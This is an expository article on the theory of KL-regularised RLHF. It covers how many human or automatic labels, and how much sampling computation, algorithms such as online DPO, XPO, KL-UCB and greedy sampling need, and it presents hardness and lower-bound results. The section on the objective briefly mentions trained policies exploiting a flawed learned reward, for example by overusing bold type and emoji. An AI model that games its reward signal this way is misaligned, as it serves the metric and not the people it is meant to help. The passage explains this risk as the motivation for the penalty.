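# Sample efficiency and computational hardness in KL-regularised RLHF

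## The KL-regularised alignment problem and its two costs

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adjusts a language model after it has learned to produce text. A developer collects judgements of the model's responses, from people or an automatic checker, and trains the model to make responses like the high-scoring ones more likely. The makers of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama 3 have all used some version of it. Theorists usually formalise the aim as maximising reward minus a penalty for moving away from the original model. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, so the problem is called "KL-regularised".

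KL-regularised alignment requires both judgements and computation, and an algorithm can need little of one but a prohibitive amount of the other. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, studied a simple class of models for which a modest number of judgements can suffice. They proved that, if a standard conjecture about computation is true, none of a large family of natural algorithms can use that few judgements and also run fast.

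### Prompts, responses and two kinds of feedback

The model receives a random prompt x and produces a response y. A policy π gives the probability π(y | x) of each response to each prompt, so a language model with fixed weights is a policy. Alignment starts from the reference policy π_ref, which is the model after pre-training or after supervised fine-tuning on examples of good answers. The reward for response y to prompt x is r(x, y), where r is an unknown function with values between 0 and R_max.

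The learner can find out about r in two ways. With absolute feedback, somebody or something scores a single response. Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF*, give as examples the chip maker NVIDIA's HelpSteer project, whose annotators score each response on five attributes such as helpfulness and correctness, and mathematics problems with known answers, where the score is simply 0 or 1. With preference feedback, the judge sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. Theorists then nearly always assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that y₁ beats y₂ is

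P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / [exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))].

This formula depends only on the difference between the two rewards. If the rewards are equal, each response has a 50% chance of being preferred. A gap of 1 raises the better response's chance to 73%, and a gap of 5 raises it to 99.3%.

In the classic pipeline, the developer draws pairs of responses from the reference policy, has people choose between them, and fits the reward function that makes the observed choices most likely. The developer then trains the policy to maximise the fitted reward minus the KL penalty, using a reinforcement-learning algorithm such as Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) replaces reward fitting and reinforcement learning with a single step that trains the policy directly on the choices.

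Absolute scores and preferences are closely related in theory. A constant added to the reward of every response to a prompt cannot be determined from preferences, but it does not change which policy is best. Foster and colleagues work with absolute scores and remark that algorithms for one setting carry over easily to the other when the learner labels two responses per prompt. Typically, only the formula for estimating the reward changes, from squared error for scores to a logistic loss for preferences. They prefer absolute scores partly because their motivating case is a strong checker, such as a program that verifies formal proofs.

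Preferences require more labels than absolute scores in the usual bounds. Zhao and colleagues analyse essentially the same two-stage algorithm under both kinds of feedback, with rewards between 0 and B. The number of labels in their guarantee includes a factor of B² for absolute scores and e^B for preferences. The difference hardly matters at B = 1, where the factors are 1 and 2.7, but at B = 10 they are 100 and about 22,000.

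The reason is that the Bradley–Terry curve is nearly flat at its ends. A response that is better than its rival by 9 units of reward loses about one comparison in 8,100, while one that is better by 10 units loses about one in 22,000. A judge who reports only winners would have to compare many thousands of pairs to reveal the difference. Rescaling the rewards to lie between 0 and 1 does not avoid the problem, because Bradley–Terry fixes the unit. If people prefer one response 99% of the time, the reward gap is 4.6. Questions with one correct answer often produce gaps this large.

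*Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) refutes the earlier conjecture that the exponential factor might be unavoidable. It shows that, at least in its setting, the factor comes from the algorithms previously analysed rather than from preferences themselves. The paper attributes the factor to comparisons between a good response and a bad one, where the good one almost always wins and the label carries almost no information. Its algorithm, SE-POPO, keeps the comparisons close enough to be informative by replacing the opponent in stages. It first learns to beat responses from the reference policy, then makes the improved policy the new opponent, and repeats this for about R_max stages. The number of labels then grows with the seventh power of R_max. Ignoring all other factors, this is smaller than the exponential only once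 R_max passes about 21, so the improvement is more theoretical than practical. The theorem also assumes that preference probabilities are linear in known features, and it measures success by plain reward with a penalty that shrinks as the data grow, so it does not directly cover the problem with β held fixed.

### The objective and its optimum

The KL-regularised objective is

J_β(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

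where the expectation runs over random prompts and over responses drawn from π. The divergence KL(π ‖ π_ref) is the average, over the same prompts and responses, of log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as π concentrates on responses that the reference policy rarely gives. The number β > 0 sets the price of each unit of divergence.

Human judgements cover a tiny fraction of possible conversations, and a fitted reward function can be badly wrong elsewhere. Zhao and colleagues mention policies that overuse bold type and emoji because the learned reward favours them. The KL penalty limits how far training can exploit such errors by keeping the policy close to the reference model. As *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) points out, the regularised objective nearly coincides with plain reward when the penalty is weak, but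 differs considerably from it when the penalty is strong enough to hold the policy near the reference. An algorithm that does very well on one objective need not do well on the other.

The best policy has a simple closed form, and the derivation takes three lines. Fix a prompt x and write Z(x) for the sum over all responses of π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β). Define the policy

π⋆(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

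Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(x, y) = β log[π⋆(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x). Substitute this for the reward in the objective, and the terms in π_ref cancel:

E[r] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) = β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π⋆).

The first term on the right does not depend on π. The second is never positive, and it is zero only when π equals π⋆. So the unique optimum is π⋆, which gives each response its reference probability multiplied by exp(reward/β) and then normalised. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) gives this proof. The formula is much older than language models. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces it to the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution of statistical physics and to work in control theory by Todorov (2007) and Kappen (2005). The paper says that the literature on fine-tuning language models largely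 rediscovered it.

The same equation yields something more useful than the optimum. The regret of a policy is the amount by which its objective falls short of the best possible value. Since the best value is β log Z(x), averaged over prompts,

J_β(π⋆) − J_β(π) = β · KL(π ‖ π⋆).

This holds exactly for every policy. Learning to do well on the objective is therefore the same as learning to imitate the distribution π⋆, which the learner cannot see and must infer from rewards. A policy must be within ε/β of π⋆ in KL divergence to have regret at most ε.

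### Coverage, with an example

How different is the optimum from the model one starts with? The coverage coefficient answers this for the single worst response:

C_cov = the largest value, over all prompts and responses, of π⋆(y | x) / π_ref(y | x).

A low coefficient means good coverage, where the reference policy already gives the best responses a reasonable share of probability. By the closed form, the ratio for each response is exp(r(x, y)/β)/Z(x). Rewards are nonnegative, so Z(x) is at least 1 and the coefficient is at most exp(R_max/β). The ratio for a given response is also at most one divided by its reference probability, because no probability exceeds 1.

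Suppose one good response to a prompt has reference probability 0.001 and reward 1, and all other responses have reward 0. With β = 0.1, the optimal policy multiplies the weight of the good response by e¹⁰, about 22,026. Its weight becomes 22.03, compared with 0.999 for all other responses combined, so its probability after normalisation is 0.957. With β = 0.5, the multiplier is e², about 7.39, and the good response has probability 0.0073. The policy that maximises the objective then still gives a useless response more than 99 times in 100.

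| | β = 0.1 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the good response under the optimum | 0.957 | 0.0073 |
| Coverage coefficient | 957 | 7.3 |
| Ceiling exp(R_max/β) | 22,026 | 7.4 |
| Best value of the objective | 0.314 | 0.0032 |
| Regret of leaving the reference policy unchanged | 0.313 | 0.0022 |
| Regret of always giving the good response | 0.0044 | 2.46 |

The last two rows follow from the regret identity. At β = 0.1, the unchanged model achieves almost none of the attainable value, and a policy that always gives the good response is close to optimal. At β = 0.5, the unchanged model is already within 0.0022 of the optimal value, and always giving the good response performs very badly because the penalty for moving so far from the original model outweighs the reward.

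Foster and colleagues informally describe the coverage coefficient as the number of responses one must draw from the reference policy to get a high reward by chance. This description fits well at β = 0.1, where a good response with probability 0.001 takes about 1,000 draws to appear and the coefficient is 957. At β = 0.5 the good response takes just as long to appear, but the coefficient is only 7.3 because the learner no longer needs to find it. Coverage measures the difficulty of the regularised problem, which a strong penalty makes easy by keeping the optimum close to the reference policy. The interesting case is a small β, where the optimum includes responses that the reference policy almost never gives.

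### Linear softmax policies and realizability

The space of possible responses is astronomically large, so no learner can estimate the reward of each one separately. It needs a way to generalise. Foster and colleagues take what is perhaps the simplest. Each pair of prompt and response has a feature vector φ(x, y) of d numbers, with length at most 1. A list of parameters θ, also d numbers and of bounded length, defines a linear softmax policy:

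π_θ(y | x) is proportional to π_ref(y | x) · exp(⟨θ, φ(x, y)⟩/β),

where ⟨θ, φ⟩ means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up. Setting θ = 0 gives back the reference policy. The formula has the same shape as the optimum π⋆, with a linear function of the features in the place of the reward.

Realizability is the assumption that π⋆ lies in the class, so that some θ⋆ reproduces it exactly. If the reward is a linear function of the features, realizability holds as long as the class includes the right parameters. Conversely, realizability implies that the difference in reward between any two responses to the same prompt is linear in the difference of their features. The learner therefore has to find d unknown numbers rather than one for every possible response, which is why the number of labels needed could depend on d instead of the number of responses.

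This class includes language models in which only the last layer is trained. The last layer turns an internal vector, computed from the text so far, into a score for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), then exponentiates and normalises the scores to get probabilities. If all the layers beneath are frozen, training can change only the weights that multiply this vector, so each token's score changes linearly with the weights. The new probability of a token is its old probability times the exponential of a linear function of the change in weights, normalised, which is a linear softmax policy.

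This argument is about single tokens, but the definition above is about whole responses. Foster and colleagues show that a linear softmax over whole responses cannot, in general, be rewritten as a chain of linear softmaxes over tokens, so realizability for one class does not imply realizability for the other. They treat the token-level class separately.

Foster and colleagues cite some evidence, from Malladi and colleagues in 2023, that fine-tuning a deep network behaves roughly as if its features were fixed. This suggests that results about this class may apply to real models, but it is not conclusive, since a network's features can also change during training. The algorithms call for more caution than the impossibility results, because an algorithm that exploits linearity may fail without it. If an approach provably fails even in the linear case, anyone who hopes it works for deep networks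 in general must explain why it would fail in the simple case and succeed in the complicated one.

### Labels, sampling queries and the two oracles

A label is one query to the source of reward, in which either a person reads and scores a response or a checker runs on it. The data cost is the number of labels. It is often the tighter of the two limits, because human labelling is expensive and running code or verifying a formal proof can be slow.

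Foster and colleagues use the number of sampling queries as a proxy for computation, where each query draws one response from a model. In their framework, a learner can label only responses it has drawn, but it may draw many more than it labels. Online DPO draws and labels the same number, because in each round it fits a policy to the labels so far, draws two responses from that policy and labels both.

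In theoretical computer science, an oracle is a black box that answers one type of query, and each query counts as one step. The weak oracle takes a prompt and returns a response drawn from the reference policy. The strong oracle takes a prompt and any parameters θ in the class, and returns a response drawn from π_θ. Both also return the response's feature vector, and the learner doesn't know a response's features until it has drawn that response. Without that last condition, a learner with unlimited time could search the whole space of responses without making any queries.

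The weak oracle is an ordinary assumption, since language models are built to generate text. The strong oracle is a generous one, because for long texts the linear softmax over whole responses may have no token-by-token form, and then there is no simple way to generate from it. Foster and colleagues' algorithms need only the weak oracle, and their lower bounds hold even for learners that have the strong one. Neither oracle returns the log-probability of a response, although real systems can often compute it. Foster and colleagues say they left it out partly because this makes the lower bound simpler to prove.

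In the example with β = 0.1, suppose there is a single feature, equal to 1 for the good response and 0 for all others. A learner that draws from the reference policy and labels every response needs about 1,000 labels to find the good one. If it labels only responses whose features it has not seen before, it still needs about 1,000 draws but only two labels. With the strong oracle, the learner can set θ = 1, which produces the good response 957 times in 1,000, so it usually finds it on the first draw.

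That last shortcut works because there is only one feature, so the learner has two directions to try, up and down. With hundreds of features, the space of possible θ is enormous, and nearly every θ may yield the same useless answers as the reference policy.

### Fast algorithms, reductions and proper exploration

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps is at most some fixed power of the problem's size. With d = 100 features, an algorithm that takes d³ steps needs a million steps, or a millisecond on a computer that performs a billion steps a second. One that takes 2^d steps would need about 40 trillion years on the same machine. Complexity theorists treat polynomial time as feasible and exponential time as infeasible. The distinction is crude, since d⁵⁰ is also polynomial, but it doesn't depend on the speed of the hardware.

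The problem size includes the number of features, the desired accuracy, the allowed failure probability and, for the running time, the upper bound exp(R_max/β) on the coverage coefficient. Including this bound loosens the requirement on running time, since an algorithm can take time exponential in 1/β and still count as fast.

A learner may need too many draws, or it may need few draws but too much calculation between them, for instance to choose the next θ. A proof about the number of draws can be unconditional, because it concerns what information the learner has received. Proofs about calculation usually rest on a reduction, a fast translation of one problem into another. If we can quickly turn every instance of problem A into an instance of problem B whose solution gives a solution to A, then a fast algorithm for B would also solve A fast, so B has no fast algorithm if A has none.

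Foster and colleagues show that a fast algorithm for alignment would give a fast algorithm for a logic puzzle called Max-k-DNF. The puzzle gives a list of conditions such as "p is true and q is false", each mentioning at most k variables, and asks for the assignment of true and false that satisfies as many conditions as possible. In the alignment version, the conditions become responses and θ⋆ encodes the best assignment. Nobody has proved that the puzzle has no fast algorithm. Its hardness follows from the Randomized Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that even randomized algorithms need exponential time for 3SAT, the problem of deciding whether any assignment satisfies a whole list of three-part "or" conditions. The hardness result for alignment therefore depends on the same conjecture.

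It also applies only to learners whose exploration is proper, meaning that every response they label is drawn directly from some policy π_θ in the class. The learner may choose θ by any method, using everything it has seen so far, but it may not look at a response before deciding whether to label it. Exploration is improper when the labelled responses are produced in any other way, such as by filtering.

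Whether a learner is proper is separate from whether it explores passively or actively. A passive learner labels whatever its current policy produces, while an active one seeks out informative responses. Online DPO is passive and proper. XPO, a variant that adds an exploration bonus to the training objective, is active but still proper, because it labels unfiltered draws from policies in the class. Any method that fits its next policy in the class by minimising a loss and then labels what that policy generates is also proper, whatever the loss. The learner in the example that drew from the reference policy and labelled only unfamiliar responses was improper, even though the reference policy is in the class, because it inspected each draw before deciding whether to label it. Algorithms that filter this way can avoid the hardness result.

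## Sample-complexity theorems: how few labels can suffice

A sample-complexity theorem gives a number of labels that is enough for an algorithm to reach regret at most ε with high probability. A lower bound gives a number of labels below which an algorithm fails on at least one problem. For KL-regularised alignment, the number of labels in the known guarantees ranges from a modest polynomial in the number of features to an exponential in 1/β, depending mostly on how the algorithm chooses which responses to label.

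### What passive exploration costs

In each round, online DPO labels two draws from its current policy, then refits the policy by minimising the DPO loss on all the comparisons so far. For a comparison in which y₊ beat y₋, the loss is

−log σ( β log[π(y₊ | x)/π_ref(y₊ | x)] − β log[π(y₋ | x)/π_ref(y₋ | x)] ), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The closed form for the optimum shows that β log(π/π_ref) is the reward function that would make π optimal, up to a constant for each prompt. The outer bracket is therefore the difference in this reward between the two responses, and the loss is small when that difference makes the judge's choice likely under the Bradley–Terry model.

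In the earlier example, a single good response has reference probability 0.001, and the useless responses have feature 0. If both draws are useless, the implied gap is zero for every θ, so the comparison gives the learner no reason to prefer one policy over another. A learner that stays at θ = 0 until the evidence favours another value keeps drawing from the reference policy. Each round then has a 0.2% chance of including the good response, so the learner waits about 500 rounds on average to see it.

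*Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024) proves this for a problem with no prompts and only two possible responses, where the reference policy rarely gives the better one. For any β below about 0.087, there is a constant probability that every policy online DPO produces in the first ½·exp(1/(8β)) rounds has regret of at least 1/8. That is about 134,000 rounds at β = 0.01 and about 36 billion at β = 0.005. The same proof covers iterative DPO, which draws a large batch from each policy and refits less often.

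Foster and colleagues restate the bound in terms of coverage. For a fixed number of features and a fixed accuracy, online DPO needs a number of labels of at least the order of

min{C_cov, exp(R_max/β)}.

C_cov is at most exp(R_max/β), so the minimum of the two is C_cov. The bound is for the worst case, and online DPO does better on many problems. When R_max is smaller than β, the exponential is less than e (about 2.72) and passive exploration needs few labels.

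Offline methods also depend on chance to include good responses, because they label a fixed set that is usually drawn from the reference policy. Xie and colleagues show that their lower bound applies to ordinary offline DPO too, and they point out that the usual guarantees for offline RLHF weaken as a coverage measure grows. The simplest version of this measure is the largest ratio π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x) over every policy in the class, not just the optimal one, so it is at least as large as C_cov. An offline learner can't react to a gap in its data, as an online learner could in principle, so it can only start with a larger dataset.

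### XPO and its exploration bonus

Xie and colleagues proposed XPO as a small change to online DPO. In each round, XPO draws one response from the current policy and the other from the reference policy. It then chooses the next policy by minimising

α · Σ log π(ỹ_i | x_i) + (DPO loss on all comparisons so far),

where ỹ_i is the response drawn from the reference policy in round i and α > 0 sets the strength of the added term. Minimising this term pushes down the probability of the responses that the reference policy typically gives.

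The added term helps a learner explore because it is a form of optimism in the face of uncertainty, the standard principle of acting as if the world were as good as the data allow. An optimistic learner either gets a high reward or finds out that its guess was wrong. The best attainable value of the objective for prompt x is β log Z(x), which equals r(x, y) − β log[π⋆(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)] for every response y. For a given reward on an ordinary response, a policy that gives this response a lower probability therefore implies a higher best attainable value. Among policies that explain the comparisons about equally well, the added term favours those that imply much better responses remain to be found.

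In the example, suppose θ ranges from −1 to 1 and the first comparison is between two useless responses. The DPO loss is then the same for every θ. Setting θ = 1 cuts the combined probability of the useless responses from 0.999 to 0.043, so the bonus selects θ = 1, and in the second round XPO draws the good response with probability 0.957. If that response had been no better than the rest, it would have won only about half its comparisons, and the DPO loss would have pulled θ back towards 0.

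The guarantee for XPO holds under realizability and a bound on how far any policy in the class departs from the reference policy. It replaces coverage by the reference policy with "coverability", which is the worst-case ratio π(y | x)/μ(y | x) over all policies π in the class, minimised over the choice of a single distribution μ. The algorithm does not need to find μ. In the two-response problem, setting μ to a fair coin keeps the ratio at most 2 for every policy, however rarely the reference policy gives the better response. The number of labels XPO needs grows in proportion to coverability times the logarithm of the number of policies, divided by ε². It also grows exponentially with R_max, because the theorem uses Bradley–Terry preferences.

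For linear softmax policies, Foster and colleagues give a label count of roughly d²/ε², which does not depend on coverage or β. With 100 features and ε = 0.1, this is a million labels, ignoring constants. At β = 0.1 and R_max = 1, the coverage coefficient cannot exceed 22,026, so these formulas give no reason to prefer XPO to online DPO. At β = 0.02, the limit is about 5 × 10²¹, and the formulas favour XPO by a very large margin. Xie and colleagues add that, because their bound has no exponential in 1/β, a learner can reduce β as it collects more data and obtain a guarantee for unregularised reward.

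### Why XPO's objective is hard to minimise

A convex function curves upwards everywhere, like a bowl, so any method that keeps moving downhill ends up at its lowest point. For linear softmax policies the DPO loss is convex in θ, but XPO's bonus is not. Write out the log-probability of a response:

log π_θ(ỹ | x) = log π_ref(ỹ | x) + ⟨θ, φ(x, ỹ)⟩/β − log Z_θ(x),

where Z_θ(x) is the sum over all responses of π_ref(y | x) · exp(⟨θ, φ(x, y)⟩/β). The DPO loss uses the difference between two log-probabilities for the same prompt. The normaliser log Z_θ(x) cancels, and what remains is ordinary logistic regression. The bonus uses one log-probability at a time, so the normaliser stays. Since log Z_θ is convex, subtracting it adds a concave term, which curves downwards, and the total can have many separate low points.

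A small β makes this worse. The curvature of log Z_θ in any direction is the variance of the features in that direction, under π_θ, divided by β². Xie and colleagues report that their objective is convex when β is well above R_max, and they expect minimisation to get harder as β falls towards zero. In that limit, β log Z_θ(x) becomes the largest value of ⟨θ, φ(x, y)⟩ over all responses that the reference policy can give. The learner then looks for the θ that fits the data and also predicts the highest reward for some response, so it must search over parameters and responses at once.

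Suppose each entry of θ can be anywhere between −1 and 1. A convex function on such a box takes its highest value at a corner, so while data are scarce and the bonus dominates, the best θ is at or near a corner. With 100 features there are about 1.3 × 10³⁰ corners. This doesn't prove that the problem is hard, since many problems of this kind can be solved without checking every corner. Xie and colleagues left open whether XPO can be implemented efficiently, and Foster and colleagues later proved that in general it cannot if the Randomized Exponential Time Hypothesis is true.

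Developers can still run XPO, because its objective is differentiable and gradient descent will find some low point. But the theorem applies only if the learner finds the global minimum in every round.

### Faster rates from the KL penalty

XPO's 1/ε² rate is also the usual one for learning without a KL penalty. If the estimated rewards are off by up to 0.01, the learner may prefer a response worse by 0.02, so the loss is proportional to the error. Errors shrink in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of labels, so halving the loss takes four times as many labels.

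The KL penalty changes this because the optimal policy shifts smoothly as the rewards change. In their 2024 paper, Zhao and colleagues bound the regret of a policy that is optimal for an estimated reward by

(1/β) · E[(estimated reward − true reward)²],

where the average runs over responses from a policy between the learned one and the optimal one. With errors of 0.01 and β = 0.1, the regret is at most 0.001. Since the squared error falls in proportion to the number of labels, halving the regret takes only twice as many. The number of labels then grows as 1/(βε) instead of 1/ε².

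The penalty improves the rate only when ε is smaller than β. The paper's lower bound, which applies to every algorithm, is of order min{1/(βε), 1/ε²} · log N, where N measures the size of the class of reward functions. With d = 100, β = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, the number of labels falls from d²/ε² = 100 million to d²/(βε) = 10 million.

To reach the fast rate, Zhao and colleagues use two stages of sampling, first from the reference policy and then from an improved one. The number of labels is of the order of

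max{D²/β², 1/(βε)} · log N.

Here D² is a different measure of coverage, which compares the squared reward error on the worst response with the average squared error on responses from the reference policy. In the example with a single feature, D² is 1,000, so at β = 0.1 the first term is 100,000, and it dominates until ε falls below 0.0001. This overstates the difficulty of such a simple problem, but it shows that poor coverage adds a fixed number of labels at the start instead of multiplying the number needed for every further gain in accuracy. The theorem assumes a realizable reward class, a finite D, and a "policy improvement oracle" that computes the optimal policy for any given reward function.

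Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, removed the coverage assumption by returning to optimism. Their algorithm, KL-UCB, estimates each response's reward, adds a bonus for uncertainty, and uses the policy that would be optimal if those inflated rewards were true. For linear rewards, the bonus is large when a response's features point in a direction where the learner has little data. The analysis assumes absolute scores and a realizable class of reward functions with values between 0 and 1.

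Their guarantee concerns cumulative regret, the sum of the regrets of the policies used in all T rounds. It is of the order of

(1/β) · d_R · log(N·T),

where d_R is the eluder dimension, a measure of how often new responses can surprise a learner that has fitted all the earlier ones. Earlier results for the same problem grew as √T. After a million rounds √T is 1,000, while log T is about 14. The average regret per round therefore falls nearly as fast as 1/T, which corresponds to the 1/(βε) rate. SpannerSampling, an algorithm by Foster and colleagues that draws many responses but labels only the informative ones, reaches the same dependence on β and ε.

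### Greedy sampling and the passive lower bound

*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proved logarithmic regret for an algorithm with no bonus, which seems to contradict the lower bound for online DPO. In each round, the algorithm draws one response from the current policy and one from the reference policy, fits the reward function that makes the observed choices most likely, and moves to the optimal policy for that reward. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this is essentially XPO with α set to zero, so it explores passively.

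The explanation lies in a factor that the phrase "logarithmic regret" leaves out. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a realizable, finite class of reward functions, the bound is of the order of

exp(1/β) · d_R · log(N·T),

where d_R is now the eluder dimension for comparisons. The exponential comes straight from the proof. Every policy that could be optimal gives each response between exp(−1/β) and exp(1/β) times its reference probability. Any response that matters to the optimal policy therefore turns up in reference draws at some minimum rate, and the learner will meet it eventually. The proof replaces deliberate exploration with this waiting time.

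Both results measure the same KL-regularised regret, but they are compatible because they vary different quantities. Wu and colleagues hold β fixed as the number of rounds grows, while the lower bound holds accuracy fixed as β shrinks. The extra factor in their guarantee is 2.7 at β = 1, 22,026 at β = 0.1, and about 3 × 10⁴³ at β = 0.01. Until the number of rounds exceeds this factor, the guarantee is weaker than the trivial bound that regret grows at most linearly with the number of rounds.

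Wu and colleagues acknowledge the factor and leave open whether it is necessary. The two-response problem suggests that some exponential factor is unavoidable, at least if the learner does not change its policy when the data are uninformative. Their simulations, which used β = 1 and six possible responses, do not test this regime. In those simulations, greedy sampling had only slightly higher cumulative regret than optimistic methods.

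The paper's offline theorem has a still larger factor. For Bradley–Terry preferences, it suffices to have

(6/β) · exp(2/β + 1) · C · log(N/δ)/ε

comparisons, where δ is the allowed failure probability and C measures how well the dataset covers the reference policy. Suppose that C = 1, log(N/δ) = 10 and ε = 0.1. The formula gives about 12,000 comparisons at β = 1 and about 8 trillion at β = 0.1. For general preferences, where no reward function need exist and one response may beat another in a cycle, the offline bound contains exp(8/β).

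*Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (Kang, 2026) obtains even faster rates by changing the measure of success to "temperature-zero regret". This is how much worse the response ranked highest by the fitted reward is than the truly best one. It can differ sharply from KL-regularised regret. In the earlier example at β = 0.5, always giving the good response has a temperature-zero regret of zero but a KL-regularised regret of 2.46.

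By this measure, greedy online learning keeps its total regret below a constant however long it runs, and greedy offline learning needs only about log(1/ε) comparisons. Besides realizability, the theorems require a compact class of reward functions and a uniform margin, meaning that under every reward function in the class, the best response to almost every prompt beats all others by at least some fixed amount. The margin is a demanding condition for language models, because changing a comma usually produces a response of almost equal quality.

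The constants in these bounds still depend on β and coverage. For pairwise comparisons and rewards of size at most B, the online bound grows as exp(8B/β). The offline bound has no such factor, but its constant depends on how strongly comparisons between responses drawn from the reference policy count against a wrong reward function. If the reward function is wrong only about a response with reference probability 0.001, about 2 in 1,000 comparisons involve that response. The required number of comparisons grows with the inverse square of this fraction. Kang also ran simulations with six responses, all equally likely under the reference policy, and β between 1/3 and 1. Cumulative temperature-zero regret levelled off after about 100 rounds, as expected when no response is rare.

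| Method | Source | What the regret measures | Bound, up to constants | Role of β and coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online DPO | Xie and colleagues | Regularised objective, each policy | Can fail for exp(1/(8β))/2 rounds | Exponential in 1/β |
| XPO | Xie and colleagues | Regularised objective, best policy found | d²/ε² labels | None |
| Two-stage sampling | Zhao and colleagues, 2024 | Regularised objective, final policy | max{D²/β², 1/(βε)} · log N labels | Coverage adds an initial cost |
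| KL-UCB | Zhao and colleagues, 2025 | Regularised objective, summed over rounds | d_R · log(N·T)/β | Linear in 1/β |
| Greedy sampling, online | Wu and colleagues | Regularised objective, summed over rounds | exp(1/β) · d_R · log(N·T) | Exponential in 1/β |
| Greedy alignment, online | Kang | Top-ranked response only, summed over rounds | A constant | The constant is exponential in 1/β |

### What the theorems take for granted

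All these results count labels and ignore the computation between them. Suppose a learner searches the linear softmax policies by brute force, allowing 100 values for each entry of θ. With 100 features, there are N = 10²⁰⁰ policies, far too many for a computer to try. Yet the factor log N in the label bounds is only about 460, so the number of labels can be small even when the search is infeasible.

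Greedy sampling and online DPO need the least computation, since for linear softmax policies fitting the data is a convex problem that is quick to solve. Wu and colleagues are right to count this as an advantage over methods that need confidence bounds, but the number of labels guaranteed to suffice is exponential in 1/β. The two-stage method needs its policy improvement oracle, which Zhao and colleagues suggest approximating by rejection sampling. This draws from the reference policy and keeps only some of the draws, and it can take a great many draws when coverage is poor.

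The optimistic methods avoid needing exponentially many labels, but they are harder to compute. KL-UCB must sample from a policy that includes an uncertainty bonus for every possible response, and Foster and colleagues note that it is not computationally efficient in their framework. XPO must find the global minimum of a non-convex function in every round, and its theorem holds however long that search takes.

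## The unconditional lower bound: poor coverage forces many samples

The number of labels XPO needs does not depend on coverage, but the number of responses an algorithm must draw can. Foster and colleagues studied algorithms that learn about the model only by drawing responses from it. They proved that when coverage is poor, there are problems on which every such algorithm must draw a great many responses, even if it labels few of them.

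### The theorem

The theorem concerns problems with rewards between 0 and 1, where θ can be any vector of length at most 1. Fix an upper limit C* on the coverage coefficient and an upper limit Y on the number of possible responses. Suppose an algorithm with the strong oracle reaches regret at most 1/4, with probability at least 3/4, on every problem within these limits. Then either it uses at least Y/8 labels, or its number of sampling queries is at least of the order of

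min{exp(β²d/2), exp(1/(2β)), C*}.

The first alternative requires labelling an eighth of all possible responses. With 20-token responses and a 50,000-token vocabulary, Y contains about 10⁹⁴ responses, so only the second alternative is realistic.

The term exp(β²d/2) grows with the number of features d, and it is at least as large as exp(1/(2β)) when d is at least 1/β³. At β = 0.05, this threshold is 8,000 features. With that many features, both exponents equal 10, so both terms are e¹⁰, or about 22,000. If C* = 100,000, the bound is therefore on the order of 22,000 sampling queries.

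### One hidden response

The proof constructs a problem with a single prompt. One response is a useless "null" response. From the remaining Y − 1, the proof picks one at random and makes it the only good response, with reward 1. All others have reward 0. The reference policy gives the good response with probability

p = max{1/C*, exp(−1/(2β))},

and otherwise gives the null response. It never produces any of the rest.

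The proof also sets the unknown parameter θ⋆ to a random direction in d dimensions. The good response has feature vector θ⋆, and every other response has a feature vector of zeros. The reward is then exactly ⟨θ⋆, φ(y)⟩, so realizability holds. This extends the earlier one-feature example to thousands of features, and the learner doesn't know which direction in feature space is useful.

When the learner draws from π_θ, its chance of getting the good response depends only on the overlap s = ⟨θ, θ⋆⟩, which is 1 when θ equals θ⋆ and 0 when the two are perpendicular:

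π_θ(good response) = p·exp(s/β) / [1 − p + p·exp(s/β)].

In the numerical example, p is 1 in 22,026. The table shows how the chance grows with the overlap, and how rarely a random direction has that much overlap.

| Overlap s | Chance that one draw gives the good response | Share of directions with at least this overlap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 22,026 | half |
| 0.05 | 1 in 8,100 | at most 1 in 22,026 |
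| 0.25 | 1 in 149 | at most 10⁻¹⁰⁸ |
| 0.5 | 1 in 2 | at most 10⁻⁴³⁴ |
| 1 | 0.99995 | only θ⋆ itself |

In 8,000 dimensions, nearly all directions are almost perpendicular to θ⋆. A typical random direction has an overlap with θ⋆ of about ±0.011, which raises or lowers the chance of success by a factor of about 1.25. Drawing from a randomly chosen π_θ is therefore hardly better than drawing from the reference policy.

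The learner must therefore either search the ball of parameters for a θ that overlaps strongly with θ⋆ or draw from the reference policy until the good response appears. When searching, the learner cannot improve its guess step by step, because a null response looks the same whether θ was a poor choice or a slightly better one.

The search would work well with few features. In eight dimensions, about one random direction in 12 has an overlap of at least 0.5 with θ⋆, so about a dozen guesses would probably be enough, compared with 22,000 draws from the reference policy. This is why the theorem needs the term exp(β²d/2).

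The good response's feature vector is θ⋆, so once the learner samples that response, it can determine the optimal policy and needs only one or two labels to confirm it. Finding the response with probability 3/4 takes about 30,500 draws from the reference policy.

### Why no algorithm does better

The proof compares the algorithm with a copy that receives the null response whenever it draws a response and a reward of 0 whenever it queries a label. The copy receives no information about the good response, so its final policy can favour that response only by luck. When there are at least nine possible responses, the copy gives the good one a probability above 1/4 in at most half of all runs.

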